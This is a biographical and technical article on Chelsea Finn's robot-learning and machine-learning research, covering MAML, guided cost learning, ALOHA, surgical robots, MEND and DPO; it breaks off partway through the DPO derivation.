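# Chelsea Finn: career and research from MIT and Berkeley to Stanford and Physical Intelligence

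## How did Finn come to robot learning at MIT and Berkeley?

Chelsea Finn is a computer scientist who works on robots that learn. Finn is a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and an assistant professor at Stanford University, where the IRIS laboratory, according to Finn's web page, studies "intelligence through robotic interaction at scale". Finn's curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT (2010 to 2014) and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley (2014 to 2018). Finn has been on the Stanford faculty since 2019 and at Physical Intelligence since 2024, and also held a research post at Google from 2018 to 2024. Finn's doctoral dissertation, about MAML, a method that prepares a neural network to learn new tasks from little data, won the dissertation award of the Association for Computing Machinery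 (ACM).

### Lizards and signs at MIT

Finn's earliest publications do not involve robots. As an undergraduate, Finn worked with Sai Ravela, a research scientist in MIT's earth sciences department, on Sloop, a program that identifies individual animals from photographs. Photographs let conservationists follow individuals over the years without intrusive physical tags, but they accumulate quickly. In MIT News' *Finding a gecko in the crowd*, Ravela estimated that one person might need 15 years to sort a catalogue of 10,000 images by hand.

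A Sloop user marked a few reference points on the animal, such as a lizard's eyes and shoulder. The software then corrected for lighting and posture, compared the pattern of spots or stripes with those in every other photograph, and ranked the catalogue by similarity. A person looked through the top twenty or so and confirmed the real matches, which Sloop used to rank the catalogue again. The second ranking helped most when a photograph showed only one flank, because opposite flanks can't be compared directly but can be linked through a confirmed match that shows both. According to MIT News, Finn worked on matching animals by geometry, using the positions of features relative to one another.

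*Relevance Feedback in Biometric Retrieval of Animal Photographs* (2014), by Finn, Duyck and colleagues, reported results for whale sharks, salamanders, geckos and two species of skink, a kind of lizard. New Zealand's Department of Conservation was already using Sloop for the skinks, a job that had taken up to half a million comparisons by eye in 2011. With Sloop, the right match was among the first 100 candidates 96% of the time for one skink species and 99% for the other. The saving was plainly large, though the reported reduction in manual labour, to 4% and 1%, seems to leave out the time people spent on the ranked lists.

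The other MIT project was about robot mapping. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to draw a map and work out its own place on it at the same time, a problem called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Small errors add up as it moves, and the best way to correct them is to recognize a place it has already passed. Signs and room numbers make good landmarks, but text fills a tiny part of the camera's view and is often blurred, and the best text readers of the day were too slow. In *Bridging Text Spotting and SLAM with Junction Features*, Wang, Finn and colleagues proposed a fast test for text based on the points where strokes meet or end. A capital E, for instance, has one T-shaped junction, two L-shaped ones and three loose ends. The robot's depth sensor also helped find text, because it could rule out candidates that did not lie on a vertical surface or had the wrong physical size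 for a sign.

Seth Teller, Finn's undergraduate adviser, co-authored the paper on signs. Finn's dissertation, *Learning to Learn with Gradients* (2018), thanks Teller for inspiring a career in research. By the time the paper on signs came out in 2015, Finn had moved to Berkeley to work with Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine.

### What it means for a robot to learn

The work at Berkeley was about policies, the functions that turn what a robot senses into what it does next. A policy is usually a neural network, which has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps, called gradient steps, in the direction that most quickly lowers the network's error.

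What counts as error depends on the method. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded demonstrations, so the error is the gap between its movements and the demonstrator's. In reinforcement learning, the robot has no demonstration to copy, so it tries things and receives a score, called the reward, for how well each attempt went. The Berkeley papers mostly use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data for a particular purpose, which avoids starting from scratch.

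### From pixels to motor commands

Robots of the early 2010s usually ran on separate modules. A vision system estimated where an object was, and a controller moved the arm to that position. When engineers used learning at all, they tended to apply it to one module, on top of a hand-designed controller. Errors in the vision system passed to the controller, and the vision system's training didn't account for which errors mattered for the task.

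In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested whether training seeing and moving together was better than training them separately. Levine and Finn contributed equally to the paper. Their policy was a single seven-layer network with about 92,000 parameters. It took in one colour image, the joint angles and speeds, and the hand's pose, and output torques for an arm's seven joints twenty times a second.

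Networks that classify photographs often discard information about where an object is, because its label doesn't depend on its location. A robot needs that information, so the middle of this network preserved it. The first three layers produced 32 maps, each showing how strongly a learned visual feature appeared at every point in the image. The next step turned each map into a probability distribution over positions and took the average position, which gave 32 points with x and y coordinates. The remaining layers worked from those points. In a test of locating an object, this design was off by 1.3 cm on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 cm for more conventional designs.

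Training was the harder part, because plain reinforcement learning methods struggled with policies of more than about a hundred parameters, and a real robot arm cannot make millions of attempts. The team used guided policy search, a method Levine had helped develop, which splits the problem into two parts.

First, the robot learned a separate, simple controller for each of several positions of the target. This was easy because the robot held the target in its other hand during training, so the software had the target's exact position. The robot ran a controller, fitted a rough local model of how the arm and objects had moved, improved the controller a little, and ran it again. Second, the big network learned to produce the same movements from the camera image, without the exact position. This was ordinary supervised learning, with the simple controllers' movements as training examples.

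Training the network only to copy the controllers would have failed, because a small mistake would put it in a situation its training data did not cover, where it would make a larger mistake and drift further off. Guided policy search deals with this by alternately training the network to match the controllers and adjusting the controllers towards what the network actually does, until the two behave alike. To save time on the robot, the researchers also pretrained the vision layers. They took the first layer from a network trained to classify photographs, then trained all three layers to predict the target's position in about 1,000 images. The full training then fine-tuned these layers for the task.

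The robot, a two-armed research machine called the PR2, learned four tasks. Levine and colleagues compared the full method with two alternatives that trained the vision layers in advance and left them fixed. One passed the visual feature points to the control layers, and the other passed only an estimated position, much as the older modular systems did.

| Task | End-to-end, training positions | End-to-end, new positions | End-to-end, visual distractors | Fixed features, training positions | Estimated position, training positions |
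|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Put a block into a shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% | 55.6% | no figure |

The last column is the most informative. The position estimates were accurate to about a centimetre, but most of these tasks allow errors of only a few millimetres. End-to-end training avoided this problem without improving the position estimates, because the network learned visual features that were useful for the movement itself. Some of the samples are small (the bottle cap had only 12 trials in new positions), but the gaps are too wide and consistent to be luck.

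Each policy needed 156 to 288 five-second attempts and three to four hours of total training time, remarkably little for 2015. But the policies did poorly when the background changed drastically or when clutter touched or hid the object, and training required knowing exactly where things were. Each network also learned only one task, more or less from scratch. In her dissertation, Finn later gave the bottle cap task as one example of this approach, which she wrote "makes absolutely no sense" from the perspective of how humans learn.

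### Working out the goal from demonstrations

In all four tasks the researchers wrote the cost function by hand, mostly as a distance between points on the robot's hand and points on the target. Some tasks are harder to express this way. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports that with a hand-written cost for sliding a plate into a dish rack, the robot learned a fast, aggressive motion and cracked a plate.

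Their alternative was to show the robot what to do and have it infer the cost function from the demonstrations. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a cost function and looks for good behaviour. It is difficult because many cost functions can explain the same demonstrations, and because judging each candidate requires working out how a robot would behave under it, which is itself a full reinforcement learning problem.

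Guided cost learning builds on an existing model of the demonstrator. Write τ for a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and c(τ) for its total cost. The model assumes that an expert produces τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

so the expert usually does something cheap, and the chance of a clumsy attempt falls exponentially with its cost. Z adds up exp(−c(τ)) over every possible trajectory, so that the probabilities sum to one. Learning means choosing c so that the recorded demonstrations come out as probable as possible. The trouble is Z, since nobody can enumerate everything a robot arm might do.

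Finn and colleagues estimated Z using samples from the policy that the robot was learning at the same time. After the robot makes a few attempts, the cost function, a neural network, changes to give the demonstrations a lower cost than those attempts. The policy then improves under the new cost, and its next attempts are closer to the demonstrations, where samples are most useful for estimating Z. Two penalties reduced the ambiguity, one by favouring costs that change smoothly over time and the other by favouring costs that fall steadily during a demonstration.

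The PR2 robot learned each task from 25 to 30 demonstrations, which people gave by moving its arm by hand. It then placed the plate correctly every time, while with the best earlier method it never did. It succeeded at pouring almonds from one cup into another 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the earlier method. With a simpler cost function that didn't use a neural network, it failed completely at pouring.

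These figures are for the policy that the robot trained together with the cost function. When the team used the finished cost function for pouring to train a new policy for a new cup position, success dropped to 34%. Success on the plate task stayed at 100%. So on pouring, the harder task, the method had learned how to pour in particular places but had only partly learned the goal. Finn and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that one could keep the policy and discard the cost function.

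Later in 2016 Finn wrote a workshop paper with Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley and later a prominent researcher in AI alignment. It linked this problem to generative adversarial networks (GANs), at the time a new way of producing realistic images. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator makes samples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is a GAN of a particular kind. The policy is the generator, the demonstrations are the real data, and the discriminator has the form

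D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

where p(τ) is the expert's probability from the formula above and q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ. The only unknown part of D is the cost, so training the discriminator to spot the robot's attempts amounts to learning the cost. Training the generator to fool it amounts to improving the policy. The equivalence holds only if one can calculate q(τ), which is possible for a robot's policy but not for a typical image generator.

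The result also helps explain why direct copying can go wrong. Suppose some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. If a network is too limited to represent both paths, simply fitting it to the data will put much of its probability between them, where the obstacle is. Adversarial training tends to produce one of the real paths, but with less variety.

### Predicting what a push will do

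Demonstrations, cost functions and image labels all take human effort. As a doctoral student, Finn interned at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, which had a room of robot arms that could gather experience by themselves. Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016) had ten arms there push hundreds of objects around in bins, and recorded about 59,000 pushes for *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*. Ian Goodfellow had introduced GANs two years earlier.

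A network learned from this video, without labels, to predict what the camera would see next, given the last images and the arm's upcoming movements. It predicted how the pixels would move, whereas earlier models had to generate each new frame from an internal summary of the scene. In the simplest version, the network assigned probabilities to where each pixel in the new frame had come from in the previous one, then averaged the colours at those locations, weighted by probability. A second version predicted ten motions for the whole image, plus masks that determined where each one applied, because the parts of a solid object move together.

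The network takes colours from the previous frame, so it doesn't need to memorize what objects look like. This gave it a larger advantage over models that redrew the scene when it was tested on objects it had never seen. Finn and colleagues trained it to predict eight steps ahead and tested it on up to eighteen. The predictions got worse further ahead, as the number of possible futures grew.

A robot can plan with such a model by considering several possible movements, predicting the images that would follow from each, and choosing the movement whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. After moving, it takes a new picture and plans again, which limits the harm from a bad prediction. Finn and Levine used this approach in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), a finalist for the cognitive robotics prize at a leading robotics conference in 2017. Because the goal is needed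 only for planning, one predictive model can in principle serve any goal that a person can express as a change in the image, whereas the visuomotor policies of 2015 needed new training for every task.

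## What did the dissertation that won the ACM award show?

Like the Berkeley robots, other deep learning systems of the time learned each task from scratch. Finn's dissertation, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, starts from that problem. Two standard image collections of the period each had 60,000 pictures in 10 classes, or about 6,000 examples of each thing a network had to recognize. Finn pointed out that human experience is closer to 10 examples each of 6,000 things.

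Pretraining a network on a large dataset and then fine-tuning it on a new task already helped a lot. It helped much less when the new task had only a handful of examples, because a large network can overfit, for example by fitting five pictures perfectly without learning anything that applies to a sixth.

Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. The idea goes back to the 1980s. By 2017, some researchers were training large networks to take in a whole set of examples and predict the answer for a new case. This approach was very general, but the network had to learn a learning procedure from scratch. Others trained networks to compare a new image with a few labelled ones, which worked well for classification but was hard to extend to robot control. Finn kept ordinary gradient steps as the learning procedure and used meta-learning only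 to find the starting parameters.

### How MAML works

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method, which they shortened to MAML. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that learns by gradient steps. Write θ for the starting parameters and L_i(θ) for the loss, or error, on task i. One gradient step on task i gives the adapted parameters

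θ'_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

where ∇L_i(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary joint training would look for a θ that makes the sum of the L_i(θ) small. MAML instead chooses θ to minimize the sum of the losses after adaptation:

Σ L_i(θ'_i) = Σ L_i(θ − α∇L_i(θ))

Training runs as one loop inside another. For each task in a small batch, the inner loop starts from the same θ and takes one or a few gradient steps using a few examples. The outer loop measures each adapted network's error on other examples of the same task and changes θ to lower those errors. Because these examples are new to the adapted network, a θ that leads to memorizing gets a poor score. Training then discards the adapted networks and repeats the process with new tasks, 60,000 times in the image experiments. After training, learning a new task is just fine-tuning from θ.

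An example with a single parameter shows how this differs from joint training. Task 1 has the loss L₁ = ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Task 2 has the loss L₂ = 2(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10 and four times as steep. Let α be 0.2. Joint training minimizes L₁ + L₂, which gives θ = 8, closer to task 2's optimum because its loss is steeper. The losses there are 32 and 8, or 40 in total.

Now the model takes one gradient step on each task. The slope of L₁ is θ, so the step on task 1 leads to θ − 0.2θ = 0.8θ, only a fifth of the way to the optimum. The slope of L₂ is 4(θ − 10), so the step on task 2 goes four-fifths of the way. The losses after these steps are 0.32θ² and 0.08(θ − 10)², and their sum is lowest at θ = 2.

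Before any learning, θ = 2 has a total loss of 130, compared with 40 for the joint solution, θ = 8. After one step on each task, the total is 6.4 for θ = 2 and 20.8 for θ = 8. Starting at θ = 2 gives the lower loss because a single step removes most of the error on task 2, so θ can start near the optimum of task 1, where learning is slow.

### The gradient of a gradient

To improve θ, the outer loop needs to know how the loss after adaptation changes when θ changes. Moving θ changes where the inner step starts, but it also changes the slope there, and so the step itself. By the chain rule, with one parameter, the outer gradient for task i is

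∇L_i(θ'_i) × (1 − α∇²L_i(θ))

where ∇²L_i is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. In the example the second derivatives are 1 and 4, so the factors in brackets are 0.8 and 0.2. The outer loop gives errors on task 2 little weight because the inner step will mostly fix them. In a network with many parameters, the second derivative becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Nobody has to write it out, since standard software can multiply it by the gradient directly, but the additional work took about a third of the computing time.

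First-order MAML, a version that needs less computation, leaves the bracket out. In the example it would settle at θ = 5, with a loss after adaptation of 10, better than joint training but worse than full MAML. Finn and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions on photographs. They suggested that the second derivatives of such networks are mostly close to zero. But Finn wrote in the dissertation that the first-order version did not work at all when robots had to learn from demonstrations.

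### Sine waves, photographs and a simulated cheetah

The first test in the 2017 paper was to reconstruct a sine wave from a few points on it, with a different height and horizontal shift for each task. From five points and one gradient step, MAML's mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 2.41 for a network with ordinary pretraining on the same waves. After ten steps, the errors were 0.35 and 2.19. Pretraining failed because the same input has a different output on each wave, so the network learned something like their average. With MAML, the network could fill in half of a wave from points that all lay in the other half, so it had evidently learned that the curves were periodic.

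Finn and colleagues tested image classification on MiniImagenet, a collection of photographs with 64 classes for training and 24 others for the final test. The network saw one or five labelled pictures from each of five new classes, then had to sort further pictures into those classes, a task where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
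|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| Matching networks, which compare images | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Meta-learner LSTM, which learns its own update rule | 43.4% | 60.6% |
| First-order MAML | 48.1% | 63.2% |
| MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |

MAML beat plain fine-tuning by a wide margin and the best rival method by a few points. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, it reached 98.7% accuracy from one example of each of five characters, while an earlier method had reached 98.4%. Its main advantage was that it also worked outside classification, where the image-comparison methods were hard to use.

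The reinforcement learning tests used simulated animals. A two-dimensional "half-cheetah" had to run either forwards or backwards, and could tell which only from its reward. Its average total reward was −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step based on 20 attempts, and 316 after three. The improvement is large, but the policy had practised both directions in training. In a fairer test, the cheetah had to match a target speed from a continuous range. MAML again adapted faster than ordinary pretraining. On some of the running tasks, pretraining was worse than starting from random parameters.

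### One demonstration for a real robot

In *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) used the method on the PR2, the robot from the earlier Berkeley experiments. The robot held an object and had to drop it into the right container, such as a cup or a bowl, and ignore two others. The policy worked from camera images, much like the end-to-end policies of 2015. For meta-training, people recorded 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects by teleoperation, controlling the robot with a virtual-reality headset and a motion controller.

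The test used objects the robot had never encountered. The robot received one demonstration, made five gradient steps on it, and then had to repeat the task with the containers in new positions. It succeeded in 90% of 72 trials. Two other policies, which took the demonstration or its final image as an input and made no gradient steps, succeeded in 25%, because they couldn't identify the target container. A programmed command opened the gripper at the end, so the robot did not have to learn when to let go.

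Finn and Yu's team also tried giving the robot only the video. That left the inner loop with no recorded arm movements to copy, so they used meta-training to learn its loss function as well. The outer loop still had recorded movements for the training tasks, and it used them to adjust the inner loss until gradient steps on video alone led to the right movements. Success fell to 68%.

The same technique let a robot learn from a video of a person. In *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018) paired videos of people with robot demonstrations of the same tasks during meta-training. After one video of a person handling a new object, the PR2 placed objects correctly in 94% of trials, pushed the right one in 89%, and picked up and placed objects in 80%. The learned loss had to cover several video frames at once because a single frame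 seldom shows what the person is doing. With a loss that treated each frame separately, the robot succeeded at pushing only 28% of the time. When people recorded the videos in another room, against backgrounds that weren't in the training data, the robot still pushed correctly about 70% of the time.

The robot could learn from one demonstration only because it had already seen hundreds of demonstrations of closely related tasks, and it used the new one mostly to identify which object to act on. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown a robot learning an entirely new motion this way. They also noted that about ten demonstrations per object was 10 to 100 times fewer than recent single-task methods needed, which matters if a robot is to handle thousands of objects.

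### What a starting point can and cannot do

MAML learns only a starting point, while other methods learn the whole learning procedure, so one worry was that MAML is less flexible. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) proved that a deep enough network, after a single gradient step, can approximate any learning algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, if the loss function is suitable, such as squared error. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

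Their experiments are more useful in practice. On tasks somewhat unlike the training tasks, such as stretched or slanted characters, MAML did better than methods in which a network takes in all the examples at once. Its starting point could also be fine-tuned for much longer than it was trained for without losing accuracy on new examples. This was tested with 100 gradient steps on 20 characters, with one example of each, and a network trained from random parameters overfitted badly.

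A harder limitation is that MAML gives only one answer even when several would fit the few examples. Finn noted that this matters in medical imaging, where a user needs to know whether to trust a classifier. The dissertation includes a probabilistic version of MAML that can produce several solutions.

### Fast learning or good features?

The most important challenge to the usual account of MAML came a year after the dissertation. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked whether the inner loop changes how the network represents images, or whether the starting parameters already contain good features that need almost no change. The last layer always has to change, because "class 1" may mean a dog in one task and an aeroplane in the next, so they looked at the layers before it.

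They trained networks with MAML, then froze every layer except the last during adaptation to new tasks. Accuracy on MiniImagenet fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They then restricted the inner loop to the last layer during training as well, and called this method ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". It roughly matched MAML on images, did at least as well on the simulated cheetah, and adapted about four times faster. They could also remove the last layer at test time and classify each picture by its similarity to the labelled examples, without losing accuracy.

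On these benchmarks, MAML does little fast learning but produces unusually good features. When Raghu and colleagues tested features without any adaptation, those from MAML training reached 48.4% accuracy with one example per class, compared with 39.7% for ordinary classification training and 32.9% for a network with random parameters. The advantage came from the outer loop's training on many small tasks. Finn and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2017, when they wrote that changing mainly the top layer might be enough if the features suited many tasks.

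The finding may not apply to tasks that differ more from the training tasks. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* mainly covers two image benchmarks whose test tasks closely resemble the training ones. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), a later method called BOIL, which adapts the earlier layers and keeps the last one fixed, beats both MAML and ANIL when the new images come from a different dataset. Adaptation may also have contributed more in robot imitation than on photographs, since first-order MAML failed there, but none of these papers tested that directly.

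Few-shot learning has since changed more fundamentally, because a large language model can now pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without a gradient step. This has the same form as the older approach that MAML competed with, in which a network takes the examples as input, but it uses far more training data and does not require researchers to define a set of training tasks. The 2026 survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces the path from meta-learning to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which also adapts without fine-tuning, by using its memory of recent attempts.

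### The ACM award

ACM gave *Learning to Learn with Gradients* its Doctoral Dissertation Award for 2018. It praised Finn for algorithms that let deep networks solve new tasks from small datasets (the award text also appears in *Tengyu Ma*, ACM's page for one of the two honourable mentions). ACM noted that much earlier work on meta-learning had relied on increasingly complex network designs, which MAML did not need. It also credited MAML with "tremendous impact on the field" and singled out the robot that learned from one demonstration. The prize was $20,000, and ACM scheduled the ceremony for 15 June 2019 in San Francisco (ACM, 2019).

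Sources disagree about the award's year because ACM names the award for the year before the announcement. Finn submitted the dissertation in summer 2018, and ACM announced the winner in May 2019. Synced's *ACM Announces Best Doctoral Paper* gives the award year as 2018, but Stanford Electrical Engineering's *ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award goes to newest EE Faculty* (2019) has "2019 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award", even though it cites ACM's announcement of the 2018 award.

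## What has Finn done at Stanford, and what has Finn said about AI safety?

After finishing the dissertation in 2018, Finn stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral scholar while working as a research scientist at Google. Finn moved to Stanford in September 2019, according to Khipu's *Chelsea Finn*, a speaker biography for a Latin American AI meeting. Finn has a joint appointment there in computer science and electrical engineering. In November 2026, Stanford still listed Finn as an assistant professor.

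Finn's Stanford lab, IRIS, works on both robotics and machine learning, and much of its best-known work does not involve robots. The lab says it has ties to Stanford's AI laboratory, robotics centre and centre for research on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses).

### Teaching, students and honours

Finn taught a course on multi-task learning and meta-learning every autumn from 2019 to 2023. Finn's web page, *Chelsea Finn*, also lists a course on deep reinforcement learning in spring 2023, 2025 and 2026. Finn had earlier helped design a Berkeley course on the same subject with Sergey Levine and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to Khipu, the Berkeley course had thousands of followers online.

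Finn's former students have mostly gone to AI companies. The Stanford IRIS lab's *Lab Members* page lists Eric Mitchell at OpenAI, Rafael Rafailov at Thinking Machines, and Archit Sharma and Annie Xie at Google DeepMind. Tony Zhao and Alexander Khazatsky each co-founded a startup, and Kaylee Burns went to the self-driving car company Waymo. Huaxiu Yao, a postdoc, became an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

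Finn's curriculum vitae lists more than a dozen honours since the ACM award. The robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association, gave Finn its early academic career award in 2022 for work on deep learning and vision-based manipulation. In 2023 Finn received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation and a Sloan fellowship, one of 22 given to computer scientists in the United States and Canada that year. In 2025 the US government gave Finn the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers.

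### Fine work with cheap arms

Robots that could do delicate work with two hands were expensive in the early 2020s, partly because they relied on precise arms and sensors. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tried to do the same work with imprecise arms, on the theory that a policy can use visual feedback to correct its errors, as people do. Zhao was Finn's doctoral student, and Finn was the last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

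The hardware, called ALOHA, cost less than $20,000. Most of that went on two working arms at about $5,600 each and two smaller arms at about $3,300 each. To teleoperate the robot, a person moves the smaller arms by hand, and the working arms copy their joint angles. Four ordinary webcams record the scene. The working arms are accurate only to 5–8 mm, while some of the tasks allow errors of only a few millimetres.

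Finn's earlier one-shot imitation experiments had used a virtual-reality headset and a hand-held controller. Copying joint angles worked better for precise tasks. With a controller, software has to work out which joint angles will put the robot's hand in the right place, and it often fails when the arm is near the limits of its movement. The weight of the small arms also steadies the operator's hands.

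ALOHA records the position of the operator's arms, and the policy learns to output those positions. If an object blocks the working arm, the operator's arm moves ahead of it, and the gap between the two determines how hard the working arm pushes. A recording of the working arm alone would lose that information.

The learning method is called ACT, for Action Chunking with Transformers (a transformer is the type of network behind modern language models). Like guided policy search, it has to stop a copied policy's small errors from building up. This problem is worse on ALOHA, which runs at 50 steps a second, so a demonstration of 8 to 14 seconds contains 400 to 700 steps where the policy can make an error.

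ACT predicts a sequence of movements, called a chunk, at a time. With chunks of 100 steps, the robot would need only four to seven predictions for the whole task. Chunks also help when a demonstrator pauses. A policy that predicts one step from the current image can learn to stay still during the pause, and then it never moves again because the image stays the same. A chunk can include both the pause and the movement that follows.

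The drawback is that a robot that carries out each chunk before looking again moves jerkily and reacts late. So ACT makes a new prediction at every step anyway, which leaves it with several overlapping predictions for the same moment. It averages them with weights

w_i = exp(−m × i)

where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m determines how quickly new observations take effect. Ordinary smoothing averages movements from neighbouring moments, which distorts them. This average uses only predictions for the same moment.

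ACT also has to handle people doing the same task differently each time. During training, a second network compresses each recorded sequence into a short code for its "style", and the policy receives that code, which makes it less likely to average different ways of doing the task. After training, Zhao and colleagues discard the second network and set the code to zero. The policy has about 80 million parameters, and training it took about five hours on one consumer graphics card.

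People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, or 100 for the hardest, which came to 10 to 20 minutes of data. Zhao and colleagues then ran each policy 25 times.

| Task | What the two arms have to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a battery in a remote control | Hold the remote still while pushing the battery in against a spring | 96% |
| Put on a shoe | Fit it on a mannequin's foot and fasten the strap | 92% |
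| Open a zip-lock bag | Hold the bag and pull the slider | 88% |
| Open a small sauce cup | Tip it over, pick it up and prise off the lid | 84% |
| Hang up a piece of tape | Cut it, pass it from one arm to the other and stick it to a box | 64% |
| Thread a velcro cable tie | Pass one end through a 3 mm by 25 mm loop in mid-air | 20% |

Earlier imitation methods never completed any of these tasks. The team tested four of them on the bag and the battery, and only the best of the four on the rest. ACT averaged 74%, with two weak results. The robot lifted the cable tie in 92% of trials, but grasped its other end in only 40% and threaded it in 20%. The tie was black, like the table, and took up a tiny part of the image, so the policy had trouble locating it.

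In simulated tasks without the averaging, success rose from 1% when the policy predicted one step at a time to 44% when it predicted chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, because the robot was then acting with almost no new observations. Adding chunks also improved two of the older methods.

ALOHA was tested under a narrow range of conditions. Each policy learned one task from scratch, and the objects started somewhere along a 15 cm line. This demands much less generalization than the unfamiliar objects in Finn's one-shot experiments, though the movements are far harder. The team published the designs and software, and non-experts could assemble the system in under two hours. Finn's group followed it in 2024 with Mobile ALOHA, which can move around.

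### From cable ties to gallbladders

Surgical robots such as the da Vinci already have two precise arms and a human operator, so they were a natural place to try the same method. The Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT, 2024) applied it to a research version of the da Vinci. According to *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025), SRT used ACT to handle tissue and needles and to tie knots.

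One change was that SRT's policy used relative movements, according to *SurgVIL* (2026), a later paper on surgical imitation learning. ALOHA's policies gave absolute joint positions, and Zhao and colleagues had found that changes in position worked worse. But a relative command such as "two millimetres left" does not depend on knowing exactly where the arm is.

Tying a knot or handling a needle is a short task, while an operation is a long series of such tasks on tissue that differs from patient to patient. SRT-H (2025), published in *Science Robotics*, therefore used two policies. The high-level policy generates an instruction in words based on the scene, either the next step or a correction to help the low-level policy recover from a mistake. The low-level policy turns the instruction into movements.

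The researchers tested SRT-H on part of a gallbladder removal, using organs outside the body. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help, according to the abstract on Stanford University's page. That is striking for such a long task, but eight is a small sample. A system with a 30% failure rate would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Organs outside the body also don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. According to *SurgVIL*, data collection is still a central bottleneck for surgical robots that learn.

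Finn was the second-to-last author of both papers, and Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University was the last. Ji Woong Kim, the first author of both, later became a postdoc in Finn's lab. The surgical robots are therefore best seen as a collaboration to which Finn's group contributed its imitation learning methods.

More recently, Finn has worked on checking a robot's actions before the robot carries them out. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) cites a February 2026 paper by Kwok, Finn and colleagues, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning for Vision-Language-Action Alignment*. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Alignment here means the movements match the instruction. According to the title, improving the check can help more than improving the policy. Finn was again second to last of seven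 authors, who also included Yuejiang Liu, a postdoc in the laboratory.

### Correcting one fact in a language model

Finn's work on language models began with the problem of correcting a trained model's outdated answers. For example, a model may name a former prime minister as the current one. Fine-tuning it on the single correct answer often goes wrong, because the model may learn only that exact wording, or its answers to unrelated questions may change.

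*Fast Model Editing at Scale*, by Mitchell, Finn and colleagues, treats model editing as a meta-learning problem. MAML learned a good starting point for ordinary gradient steps. The paper's method, MEND, instead learns a better step from the model's existing parameters. It computes the ordinary gradient for the correction, and a small editor network then turns that gradient into a different change to the parameters.

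For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has about 16.8 million numbers, one for each parameter. But for each word or word fragment in the correction, the gradient is the product of two lists of 4,096 numbers, one for what went into the layer and one for the error that came back. A small network can serve as the editor because it only has to transform those two lists, or 8,192 numbers.

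The researchers train the editor on many example corrections. After each one, they measure whether the model gives the new answer, even when the question is worded differently, and whether its output on unrelated text stays the same. In their experiments, MEND was the only method that worked well on models with more than 10 billion parameters, and training the editor took less than a day on one graphics processor. Mitchell was the first of five authors, Finn was the fourth, and the Stanford linguist Christopher Manning was the last.

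### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Companies that train chatbots usually want answers that are correct and that people prefer. In 2022, the standard method of training for preference had two stages. First, people compared pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would choose. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce answers with high rewards. This was complicated and often unstable, and it required running several large networks at once.

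*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, by Rafailov, Finn and colleagues, replaces both stages with one ordinary loss function. The derivation starts from the goal of the second stage, which is to get a high reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x without moving too far from the original model, π_ref. A number β sets how strongly to penalize that movement. The best possible policy for this goal is

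π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

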